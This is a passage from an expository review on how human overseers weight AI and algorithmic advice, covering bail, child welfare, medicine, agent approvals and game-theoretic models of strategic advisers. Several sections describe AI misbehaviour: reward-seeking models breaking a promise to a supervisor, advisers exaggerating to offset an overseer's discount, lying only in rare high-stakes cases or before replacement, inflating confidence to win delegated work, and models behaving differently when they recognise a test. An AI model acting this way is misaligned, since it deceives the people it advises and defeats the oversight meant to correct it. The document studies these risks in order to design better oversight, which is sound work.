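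A software fault fed the tool some wrong inputs, often zeros in place of real history, so some scores were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the correct scores and compared them with those workers saw. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those labelled by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the others. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

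The workers had heard the call and could look up the family's records in the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The tool showed them only a score. Listing the score's inputs might have exposed the fault, but De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that workers might instead have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

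Workers could have followed wrong scores less often without noticing any errors, simply by combining the score with their own reading of the case. In that case, a very low score should still have prevented some investigations, but workers apparently investigated cases that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate however low the displayed score was. Their own evidence in those cases was probably strong enough to justify an investigation regardless of the score.

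They still took the tool into account. They investigated 71% of the cases that the correct scores would have labelled mandatory, up from 58% before the tool was introduced, while their overall investigation rate stayed at around 45%.

The study can't show how much harm the wrong scores did. The researchers could not recreate the faulty scores for earlier calls, so they don't know how many of the wrongly labelled cases workers would have investigated anyway. Their benchmark is also the tool's corrected score, not what happened to the child. Some independent evidence supports the workers' judgment. Among investigated cases with scores of 11–15, more than half of those whose scores were too low led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others. But when workers dropped a case, no investigation could show whether they were right.

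The fault also produced errors that people were in a good position to catch, because the correct data were a few clicks away. An algorithm that is working properly makes other kinds of errors, and bail decisions show how well people handle those.

### Bail judges who override an algorithm

Judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city decide which defendants to release before trial. By law, they may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scores this risk and recommends release or detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges. The judges detained 12% of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

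Strict judges will see less misconduct than lenient ones just because they release fewer people, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this by comparing judges, who see similar mixes of defendants because cases reach them more or less at random within a shift. Suppose that, among defendants below some risk score, one judge releases 80% and 12% of those released commit misconduct, while another judge releases 90% and 14% of those released do. A straight line through these two points reaches 16% at a release rate of 100%, which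 is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group. The researchers fitted such lines across the judges for a range of cutoff scores.

Without the random assignment, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumed about the detained defendants.

The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. The other 10% of judges, working with the algorithm, did better than the algorithm alone.

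The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on the information it used. The two groups therefore differed in discrimination, in the sense used earlier, rather than in their level of reliance. To find the source of this difference, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's information alone. The better judges outperformed this model, which suggests that they made good use of other information. The other judges did worse than the model, so whatever else they considered seems to have added noise.

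In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting money bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, and they became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. The two groups had similar years of experience and political affiliations, but the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

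These results depend on the assumption that judges want only to prevent misconduct. A judge who also had another aim, such as keeping parents with their children, would look unskilled by this measure. The results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants, so other aims are less likely to explain the whole gap.

The estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise to identify reliably the best judges, which makes it hard to let only those judges override the algorithm. This is true even with hundreds of cases per judge on average. An organisation with fewer decisions, or less random assignment, would find it even harder to identify its best decision-makers.

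### Investment advice with and without a banker

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment with a large European savings bank, whose customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from a banker working with the AI. HEC Paris, where two of the researchers work, reports that giving bankers the final say did not necessarily lower the quality of the advice. It also reports that customers followed the bankers' advice more closely than advice from the AI alone, and attributes this to the comfort of having a person involved.

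Here the banker and then the customer weigh the AI's advice. If the banker changes the advice little but makes customers more willing to follow it, the banker mainly increases the AI's influence. That helps customers when the AI is right but makes its errors more harmful.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, measured how far people follow such advice without a banker in between. They recruited 400 South Korean employees who already had to choose investments for their workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a cautious AI recommendation, and could then revise their choices. A bonus depended on performance.

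The two groups' final portfolios differed by about 37% as much as the recommendations did. This is close to the average weight Bailey and colleagues found for advisers with a neutral description. Eighty-one percent of participants revised their portfolios, and those who did made about half the suggested adjustment. Adding a short rationale made no detectable difference.

No portfolio was correct for everyone, so the experiment can't show whether 37% was too little. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably change their expected return relative to that risk. The researchers could attribute the change in risk to the advice because they assigned the recommendations at random. A bank's records alone would not be enough to do this, since cautious customers might seek out cautious advice.

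### Elections, lawsuits and time

The weight people give advice can also depend on what happens to them if they are wrong. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* examines bail decisions by Kentucky judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. Recommendations of lenient bail increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that recommendations change what judges risk by making certain decisions. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's recommendation may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

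Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so giving the algorithm more weight brought no clear gain in accuracy.

Doctors may face a similar pressure from malpractice law. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a NEJM AI study by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, in which mock jurors considered cases where a radiologist had missed an abnormality on a scan. When an AI had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in a brain bleed case and 78.7% in a lung cancer case. Jurors were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had missed the abnormality too,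 or if they learned the AI's error rate.

This could change decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that a missed bleed is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary follow-up test. The radiologist should then order the test if the chance of a bleed is above 2%. If the threat of a lawsuit makes a miss twice as bad for the radiologist when the AI has flagged the scan, the threshold falls to 1%, and the AI's flag leads to more tests even though it is no more reliable than before.

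The order of work also affects blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports a follow-up study in which 282 people read about the brain-bleed case. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it. That fell to 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Recording a first judgment may therefore protect doctors legally even where it does little to improve accuracy, as in the heart-sound experiment. But Bettelheim questions whether doctors have time for a second reading.

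Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether it matters if the AI recommends standard care. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a physician chose either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. They rated how reasonable the decision was on a scale from 1 to 7:

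| Physician's decision | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 whichever dose the physician chose, slightly more than the 0.3 gained by choosing the standard dose. The results for German physicians were in the same direction but less consistent. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts to judge malpractice.

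All these cases are hypothetical, and courts have set few precedents. The cases also begin with a patient who has been harmed. A doctor who rightly overrules a false alarm usually isn't sued, because no patient was harmed, so the legal risk falls mainly on doctors who disagree with the AI and turn out to be wrong.

Limited time also restricts what an overseer can add. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written risk report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. The report included some details that the algorithm didn't use, but the judges had little chance to look further. The child-welfare workers had heard the call and could search the records, which may partly explain why they used their discretion better.

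### Approving and interrupting AI agents

Someone supervising an AI agent may have to make dozens of small decisions an hour. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, which by default requires the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used fully automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40%.

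Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy, in which new users check each step in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

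Not requiring a person to approve every action could improve oversight, because someone who has to review many harmless actions may have little attention left for the one that matters. Reviewers with a high approval rate also aren't necessarily careless. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* highlights a 93% approval rate for agents' requests, but if 93% of the requests were sound, a perfect reviewer would also have approved 93% of them.

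But the interruption figures are weak evidence that people catch errors. Users with automatic approval can't refuse an action beforehand and have to interrupt to stop it, so some interruptions merely replace refusals. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. The records also can't show how many harmful actions nobody interrupted.

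Anthropic also did not assign people to gain experience. Those who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product, and they may have supervised it differently from the start. They may also give it different work. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions could have fallen because people sensibly gave a better agent more freedom or because they became complacent.

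Complex work seems to get less step-by-step supervision. On Anthropic's public API, humans were involved in some way in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Users don't always make these choices themselves. Many agents load "skills", files of instructions for particular kinds of work, and some of these tell the agent not to ask for approval. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026) finds that these instructions spread mainly through a few widely copied files, not through users weakening approval requirements in their own copies. A low rate of approval checks may therefore reflect a decision by a skill's author rather than by the user.

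### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that people who supervise AI agents gradually lose the skills they need to do it. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that the more a system does automatically, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. Agents add to the problem by producing more text than people can review and requesting so many approvals that people stop paying attention.

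Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat users' approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour agents that write fluent, confident summaries, which make careful checking even less likely.

The cited evidence includes research on other kinds of automation, developers' accounts of losing concentration, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. It also includes interviews and observations of experienced developers, some of whom assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is good evidence that people take shortcuts, but weaker evidence that they lose skill, because they may have taken similar shortcuts before they used agents, and writing an essay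 is a different task from catching an agent's mistakes.

Fact-checking raters, however, seem to have improved with practice, and users of Claude Code interrupt it more as they gain experience. But neither result shows how well people would do without AI after years of relying on it. The child-welfare workers could correct wrong scores partly because they had learned the job without a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired later would do as well.

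Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must keep track of as they happen. They also expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. These arguments give reason to doubt that adaptation will be enough, but they don't establish how fast skills decline or whether they decline in every kind of oversight.

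Such a decline might easily not show up in ordinary performance records. If the person's typical error in the earlier numerical example grew from 10 to 15 and they gave the AI correspondingly more weight, the combined error would rise only from 5.1 to 5.6. The organisation would see little change until the AI failed and the person had to work alone, with a typical error 50% larger than before.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether overseers catch them, and giving those who miss them a break or more training. With planted errors, the right answers are known, which is not the case in ordinary records. An organisation could also assign planted errors to overseers at random, though they test only the kinds of error someone has thought to plant.

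## Game theory: how to weight an adviser with aims of its own

Unlike the planted errors used to test overseers, a strategic adviser's mistakes would be its own choice, and it could take into account how much weight the overseer gives its advice. The formula for the best weight treats the AI's errors as fixed, so it fails when the errors depend on the weight.

Game theory can be used to analyze how an overseer and an adviser with aims of its own respond to each other. Saying that an adviser "wants" a result here means only that it tends to give whatever advice produces that result, whether or not it has a conscious plan. As before, the numerical examples are invented unless credited to a study.

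### Why an AI adviser might be strategic

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. A grader, often a program, scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers intend, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

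Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call the second tendency reward-seeking and propose a way to measure it. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run and trained copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

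| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The same trend appeared in harmless style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or OpenAI's leadership. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every authority.

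These results don't show that any released model misleads the people it advises. The versions had no safety training and came from a single training run, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The grader in the documents was a program that scores code, not a person taking advice. The experiment makes it plausible that a model trained on human approval would shape its advice to win approval, but it did not test this.

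### Why a fixed discount fails

Suppose an overseer always moves a share w of the way from their first estimate to the advice, and the adviser wants the final judgment to be higher by b than honest advice would make it. Raising the advice by one unit raises the final judgment by w, so the adviser has to exaggerate by b/w. If w is 0.5 and b is 5, it exaggerates by 10. If the overseer becomes suspicious and halves the weight to 0.25, the adviser exaggerates by 20. The final judgment is still 5 too high, and the overseer now makes less use of whatever the adviser knows.

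*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser that also knows the overseer's starting point and has a target for the final judgment. If the overseer starts at 150 and gives advice a weight of 0.25, an adviser with a target of 170 reports 230, which moves the final judgment to exactly 170.

Consulting a second AI doesn't necessarily help. If the adviser knows that the overseer always consults the second AI and can predict its answer, the adviser can adjust its own advice to offset that answer and still bring the overseer's judgment to its target. In Liu and Sinchaisri's basic model, the adviser misses its target only when it doesn't know whether the overseer will consult the second AI. Even then, the overseer may gain little. Suppose the truth is 0, the adviser's target is 10, and the second AI would correctly answer 0 and receive half the total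 weight. If the overseer consults it at random half the time, the adviser does best by giving advice that leads to a judgment of 12 without the second AI and 6 with it. The overseer's typical error is then 9.5, only slightly less than the 10 it would be if they never consulted the second AI.

All this assumes that the adviser knows how much weight its advice will get. An AI might learn this from an overseer's past decisions. It wouldn't need to explicitly calculate how much to exaggerate, because training that rewarded a certain result would favour whatever amount achieved it.

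Discounting does help against a bias that the adviser doesn't choose. In the earlier example, the person's typical error was 10, the AI's was 6, and the best weight on the AI was 0.74. Suppose the AI's advice also contains a random bias that averages zero and has a typical size of 8. The AI's error variance rises from 36 to 100, the same as the person's, so the best weight falls to 0.5. An overseer who uses that weight has a typical error of 7.1, compared with 7.8 for one who stays at 0.74. If the bias were the same in every case, the overseer could do better by estimating it from past cases and subtracting it.

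An overseer may need to give extra weight to advice from an AI that wants approval. Suppose the AI reports a figure halfway between its own estimate and the overseer's first opinion, because people like advice that agrees with them. An overseer who would give the AI's honest estimate a weight of 0.74 should give this figure a weight of 1.47, which puts the final answer beyond the reported figure, further from the first opinion. Few overseers could know how far the AI had shaded its advice, so it is safer not to show the AI the first opinion.

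### Limiting how far advice can move a judgment

A cap on how far advice can move the overseer's judgment limits the harm even if the adviser knows about the cap. For example, an overseer could use the normal weight of 0.74 but never move more than 10 from their first estimate. Once the adviser has pushed the judgment that far, further exaggeration achieves nothing. The table gives the overseer's typical error in the running example, assuming that errors are unrelated and normally distributed:

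| Largest move allowed | Honest AI | AI that always pushes upwards | AI that always pushes away from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5.1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| 10 | 5.8 | 14.1 | 19.0 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 11.2 | 14.3 |
| 0 (ignores advice) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A cap of 10 does little harm when the AI is honest, because honest advice would move the overseer by more than that in only about a quarter of cases. But it still lets a hostile AI nearly double the overseer's error. If the AI is either honest or always pushes away from the truth, a cap of 10 is better than ignoring the advice only when the probability that the AI is honest is above about 80%. For a cap of 5, the threshold is about 69%.

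Limiting how far an AI can move each judgment doesn't limit its total effect over many judgments. If it pushes a thousand estimates up by 10, their average also rises by 10. If each final judgment becomes the starting point for the next, ten such pushes can move the estimate by 100. The overseer's starting estimates therefore have to come from a source the AI can't influence.

### Cheap talk

An overseer who knows the adviser's bias still can't correct for it by subtracting the exaggeration. An adviser that expects the overseer to subtract 10 will exaggerate by a further 10, and the overseer will then want to subtract 20. Neither side has a reason to stop, so the overseer can't trust any exact figure the adviser gives.

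Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information the adviser can still convey. Their model is called cheap talk because sending a message has no direct effect on either party's payoff and the overseer can't verify what it says. In the standard example, the truth is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the adviser knows it exactly. The overseer wants a judgment equal to the truth, while the adviser wants one that is higher by b. Each party's loss is the square of the distance between the actual judgment and the one it wants.

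Only vague messages are credible. At b = 0.05, the adviser can distinguish at most three ranges:

| Message | Range of the truth | Overseer's best judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

At each cut-off, the adviser must be indifferent between the two neighbouring messages. If the truth is 0.133, it wants a judgment of 0.183. "Low" leads to a judgment of 0.067 and "middle" to 0.300, each 0.117 away from 0.183. The adviser prefers "low" if the truth is slightly lower and "middle" if it is slightly higher. It is always tempted to choose the higher message, so the higher ranges have to be wide enough that doing so would overshoot the judgment it wants.

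Each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, so N ranges fit only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. For b = 0.05, this quantity is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so at most three fit. For b = 0.25, it reaches 1 with two ranges, so no message is informative and the overseer should ignore the adviser.

The overseer can do better by fixing a rule in advance. Suppose they commit to adopting whatever figure the adviser proposes. The adviser then has no discount or correction to offset, so it proposes the truth plus b. A rule that adopts any figure up to a maximum of 1 − b is better still. These are the typical errors under each arrangement:

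| What the overseer does | b = 0.05 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the adviser | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Interprets the messages freely | 0.126 | 0.289 |
| Adopts any figure | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Adopts any figure up to 1 − b | 0.048 | 0.204 |

So it can make sense to give advice full weight even when the adviser is known to be biased, if the bias is small compared with what the adviser knows and the overseer can't. But the rule of adopting every figure is hard to keep. When b is 0.25 and the adviser proposes 0.5, the overseer can work out that the truth is 0.25 and will want to use that instead. An adviser that expects this will stop proposing figures that reveal the truth. An organisation can prevent this by making the rule part of its procedure, as it does when it routes some cases to an AI. It also needs a good estimate of the bias, because adopting every figure from an adviser with b =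 0.4 would be worse than ignoring the adviser.

In this model, an adviser's superior knowledge makes it more useful, even if it is biased. How much the overseer can learn depends on the size of the bias relative to the overseer's uncertainty. If the overseer could already narrow the truth to a range of 0.2, and the adviser knew that range, a bias of 0.05 would be enough to make every message uninformative. An overseer who knew less could still learn something from the same adviser.

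The model leaves out evidence, however. An AI can quote a document or supply code, and the overseer can check the quotation or run the code whatever the AI's aims are. The AI can still choose what to show, but it can't exaggerate freely. This is another reason to show fact-checking raters evidence instead of verdicts, though this helps only if the raters can check that the quotations are real and in context.

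### Reputation

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) summarises Sobel (1985) as showing that an adviser may communicate more honestly over repeated interactions to build credibility. But the adviser can later use that credibility to make a lie more effective.

An adviser gains from lying when the immediate benefit is larger than the chance of getting caught times the value of the influence it would lose. Suppose an AI expects to influence 100 more decisions, each worth 1 to it, and the overseer would catch a lie half the time and then stop listening. The AI gains from lying only if the lie is worth more than 50 to it. With only four decisions left, that threshold falls to 2. An adviser can therefore be accurate on every routine case and still lie when the stakes are high or when the overseer is about to replace it.

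Its track record would barely show this. An AI that is right 95% of the time when honest, but lies in 1% of cases, is still right about 94% of the time. An overseer would need to check roughly 4,000 cases to have a good chance of telling it from an honest AI, even if they knew that an honest AI would be right exactly 95% of the time. If the AI lies only in rare, high-stakes cases, its record may not contain any lies.

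A longer record on routine cases doesn't help an overseer tell whether an AI is strategic if a strategic AI would behave exactly like an honest one on those cases. If the overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI is strategic, the chance is still 10% after 10,000 good answers. The record can be misleading because it does show how capable the AI is. That is a good reason to give the advice more weight on routine cases, but it is not evidence about how the AI will behave when lying would serve its aims.

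An adviser that always lies is easier to handle than one that lies occasionally. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) tests a method that learns how far to trust each of several experts, one of them adversarial. When the adversarial expert always gave the opposite of the right preference, the method learned to reverse that expert's answers. When the expert did so only some of the time, at random, the method could only give it less weight. A strategic adviser is even harder to handle because it chooses when to lie, so a weight based on its average reliability is wrong for the cases that matter most.

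### Strategic confidence

Arghal and colleagues apply the idea of reputation to an AI's statements of confidence. In their model, a user can do a task alone, which takes effort but always succeeds, or pay an AI a smaller fee to try it. The AI knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. It may be honest, or strategic and act only to collect fees. The user doesn't know whether the AI is honest or how able it is.

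Arghal and colleagues prove that in the two-period version of this game, a strategic AI never reports honestly in equilibrium. If the user expected every AI to be honest, they would blame bad luck for a failure after a high-confidence report. A strategic AI could then claim high confidence on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation for honesty.

The AI may also have a reason to report too little confidence. The user sees whether the AI succeeds only if they delegate the task, so an AI that expects to fail can protect its reputation by reporting low confidence so that the user turns it down. This can happen only if the user believes that most AIs are strategic. Missing outcomes, which made it hard to judge human decisions in child-welfare and bail records, can also help an adviser hide its weaknesses.

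The researchers then put a language model in the AI's role and told it the true probability that it would succeed at each task, so that any false report would reflect incentives and not a lack of self-knowledge. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it would probably fail. By the researchers' calculation, this misreporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation. About 71% of that loss came from information missing from the reports, so even a user who fully understood how the model reported could not recover it.

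The experiment shows that incentives alone can make a model's confidence reports less informative. The researchers assigned the role and its incentives, so the finding doesn't establish that deployed models inflate their confidence to win work.

### Worst-case rules

An overseer may not know what a misaligned adviser wants, and so may be unable to put a value on b. In *Robust Trust*, Dworczak and Smolin (2026) look for the rule that gives the overseer the best guaranteed result in that case. Their model assumes a known probability that the adviser is aligned, in which case it reports its belief truthfully. A misaligned adviser can report anything, and the overseer assumes that it will do as much damage as it can.

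The best rule has what Dworczak and Smolin call a trust region. The overseer takes reports within this region at face value and treats any report outside it as if it were at the edge. For a yes-or-no question, the region is a range of probabilities around what the overseer would believe without the adviser.

Their main example is a doctor who decides whether a patient needs further tests. The doctor and the AI have separate and equally informative evidence, the patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and both kinds of mistake are equally costly. Their formula gives these trust regions:

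| Probability that the AI is aligned | Reports taken at face value | How a report of "99% likely to be sick" counts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | None | 50% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% | 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% | 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% | 92% |

Suppose the doctor's own evidence suggests a 30% chance that the patient is sick, and the AI reports 95%. Combining the two at face value gives 89%, so the doctor should order tests. If there is only a 75% chance that the AI is aligned, its report counts as 64%. The combined probability falls to 43%, and the doctor should not order tests.

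Under this rule, the overseer can trust moderate reports because a misaligned adviser does more damage with extreme ones. It reports that a patient is almost certainly healthy when they are probably sick, and almost certainly sick when they are probably healthy. An extreme report could therefore come from either an aligned or a misaligned adviser, and the edge of the region is the correct belief given both possibilities. So the overseer doesn't need to commit to this rule in advance, as they would to the rule of adopting a biased adviser's figures.

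When the overseer has only two options and no evidence of their own, however, they should follow every recommendation or none. Suppose an AI agent proposes 100 actions, of which 95 are harmless and 5 dangerous, and an advising AI can tell them apart. Approving a harmless action gains 1, approving a dangerous one loses 100, and blocking an action gains nothing. Approving all the harmless actions would therefore gain 95, and approving all the dangerous ones would lose 500. The overseer should follow the adviser if the probability that it is aligned is above 500/595, or 84%, and otherwise block everything. If approving a dangerous action lost only 10, the threshold would be 95/145, or 66%, and below it the overseer should approve everything without consulting the adviser.

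Even a mostly misaligned adviser can be useful when a question has many possible answers. Suppose one of ten files contains sabotage and the AI names a file. If it names the right one 20% of the time, checking the file it names is twice as likely to find the sabotage as checking one at random. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the minimum probability of alignment at which advice can help is never above one half and can be as low as one divided by the number of possible states of the world.

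### Applying worst-case rules to AI

The most demanding assumption is that the overseer knows how likely the AI is to be aligned. A track record can't supply this probability if a misaligned AI behaves well on routine cases. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, avoid this assumption by asking how much weight a designer wants to give the worst case. As that weight grows, the best policy moves in steps from full trust to full distrust, starting with the groups of cases where caution brings the best return. This makes the choice explicit, but someone still has to decide how much the worst case should count.

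Using many copies of one model adds a risk that the expected loss doesn't capture. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, and an organisation uses it for 1,000 decisions. If each decision had a separately trained adviser with an independent 10% chance of misalignment, about 100 decisions would have a misaligned adviser. With copies of one model, there is a 90% chance that no decisions would have a misaligned adviser and a 10% chance that all 1,000 would. The expected loss is the same in both cases, so Dworczak and Smolin's rule doesn't change. But an organisation that could survive 100 bad decisions but not 1,000 should use a narrower trust region than the table shows.

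The protection is also weaker when the AI knows much more than the overseer. The doctor in the example has evidence as good as the AI's and can often outweigh a clipped report. An overseer who understands much less than the AI has little evidence to weigh against its advice and, for yes-or-no decisions, is close to having to trust the AI completely or not at all.

However, the rule may be too cautious for many misaligned AIs. An AI that favours its developer's products has no reason to misreport a heart attack. An overseer who assumes the worst case is protected against an adviser that opposes them on every question, but loses some correct and urgent warnings. If an AI's likely aims conflict with the overseer's only on certain subjects, it makes sense to clip its reports more on those subjects.

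### Several advisers with different aims

An overseer may be able to offset advisers' biases by consulting several advisers with different aims. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who consults several medical AIs. Each AI prefers better treatment but also favours its own company's drugs. Every drug has only one maker, so if all the relevant companies have an AI in the market, these biases can cancel out when the AIs' aims are averaged.

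The general condition is that some weighted average of the advisers' payoffs, plus a constant, stays within ε of the overseer's payoff for every action and every state of the world. For numerical estimates with squared losses, two advisers meet this condition exactly if one aims for a judgment 5 too high and the other for one 5 too low. They don't meet it if one aims for 5 too high and the other for 10 too high, because no weighted average of their aims removes the upward bias.

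Under this condition and some others, Collina and colleagues prove that the overseer's expected payoff is at most 2ε below what a perfectly aligned adviser would provide. On a payoff scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.05 means a loss of at most 0.1. The argument has three steps:

1. Any adviser could switch to the advice that a perfectly aligned one would give. The overseer would then make the same decisions whichever adviser had switched.
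2. In equilibrium, no adviser gains by switching. Each one must therefore do at least as well already as it would if the overseer had perfectly aligned advice.
3. The same must be true of any weighted average of the advisers' payoffs. One such average is within ε of the overseer's payoff, so the overseer must also do nearly as well. The approximation can cost ε on each side of the comparison, which gives 2ε.

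Averaging the advisers' answers doesn't give the overseer this benefit. To test the condition, the researchers had a language model rate films under 100 variations of a prompt and compared the results with average human ratings. The best weighted combinations had 71–75% less squared error than the best single variation, but a simple average of the variations had more error than that variation. The researchers also simulated competition in small games with at most five or six advisers. In most cases, adding a second adviser raised the overseer's payoff significantly.

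Copies of one model would not provide this competition. If they all have the same aim, any weighted average of their aims is that same aim, so ten copies are no better than one. Models from different developers may also share a bias if their training is similar. For example, if they all seek the overseer's approval, no weighted average removes that aim. The film ratings don't test this problem, because none of the variations had anything to gain from the answer.

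The proof also covers only the case where one adviser changes its behaviour alone. If advisers can coordinate, they may all withhold the same information, even though each would gain by revealing it if the others didn't respond. Similar models might do this without communicating, because each could predict what the others would say.

The basic version also assumes that all the advisers have the same information, and that the overseer knows how each one behaves and draws the right conclusions from what it reports. An overseer who can't follow the advisers' reasoning may not recognise the honest answer when one of them gives it.

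Collina and colleagues describe a version that requires less of the overseer during each conversation. The overseer evaluates all the advisers in advance and uses only the one that would give the best results on average. The 2ε guarantee then holds without further conditions on what the conversations can convey. But the evaluation has to include cases with known answers that resemble the ones that matter, and the advisers have to behave the same way afterwards. In the theory, each adviser commits to a fixed way of responding, much as a developer does by releasing a model with fixed weights. But a fixed model can still give honest advice when a case looks like a test and biased advice otherwise. Højmark and colleagues quote models that recognised an evaluation as a test and chose their answers accordingly.

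## Experiments with biased or deceptive advisers

In the cheap-talk model, the overseer knows the adviser's bias and interprets every message accordingly. Real overseers may know only that a bias exists, or may have no warning. Experiments can show whether people discount the advice enough in either case, and how much their suspicion worsens their decisions when the adviser is honest.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

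Doctors, stock analysts and other professionals often have to disclose conflicts of interest, or personal stakes in what their clients decide. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether disclosure protects the clients. They assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined jars of coins up close and suggested a value for each. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator's answer was accurate, while two other groups of advisers earned more when it was too high. In one of those two groups, the conflict was disclosed to the estimator on the advice sheet.

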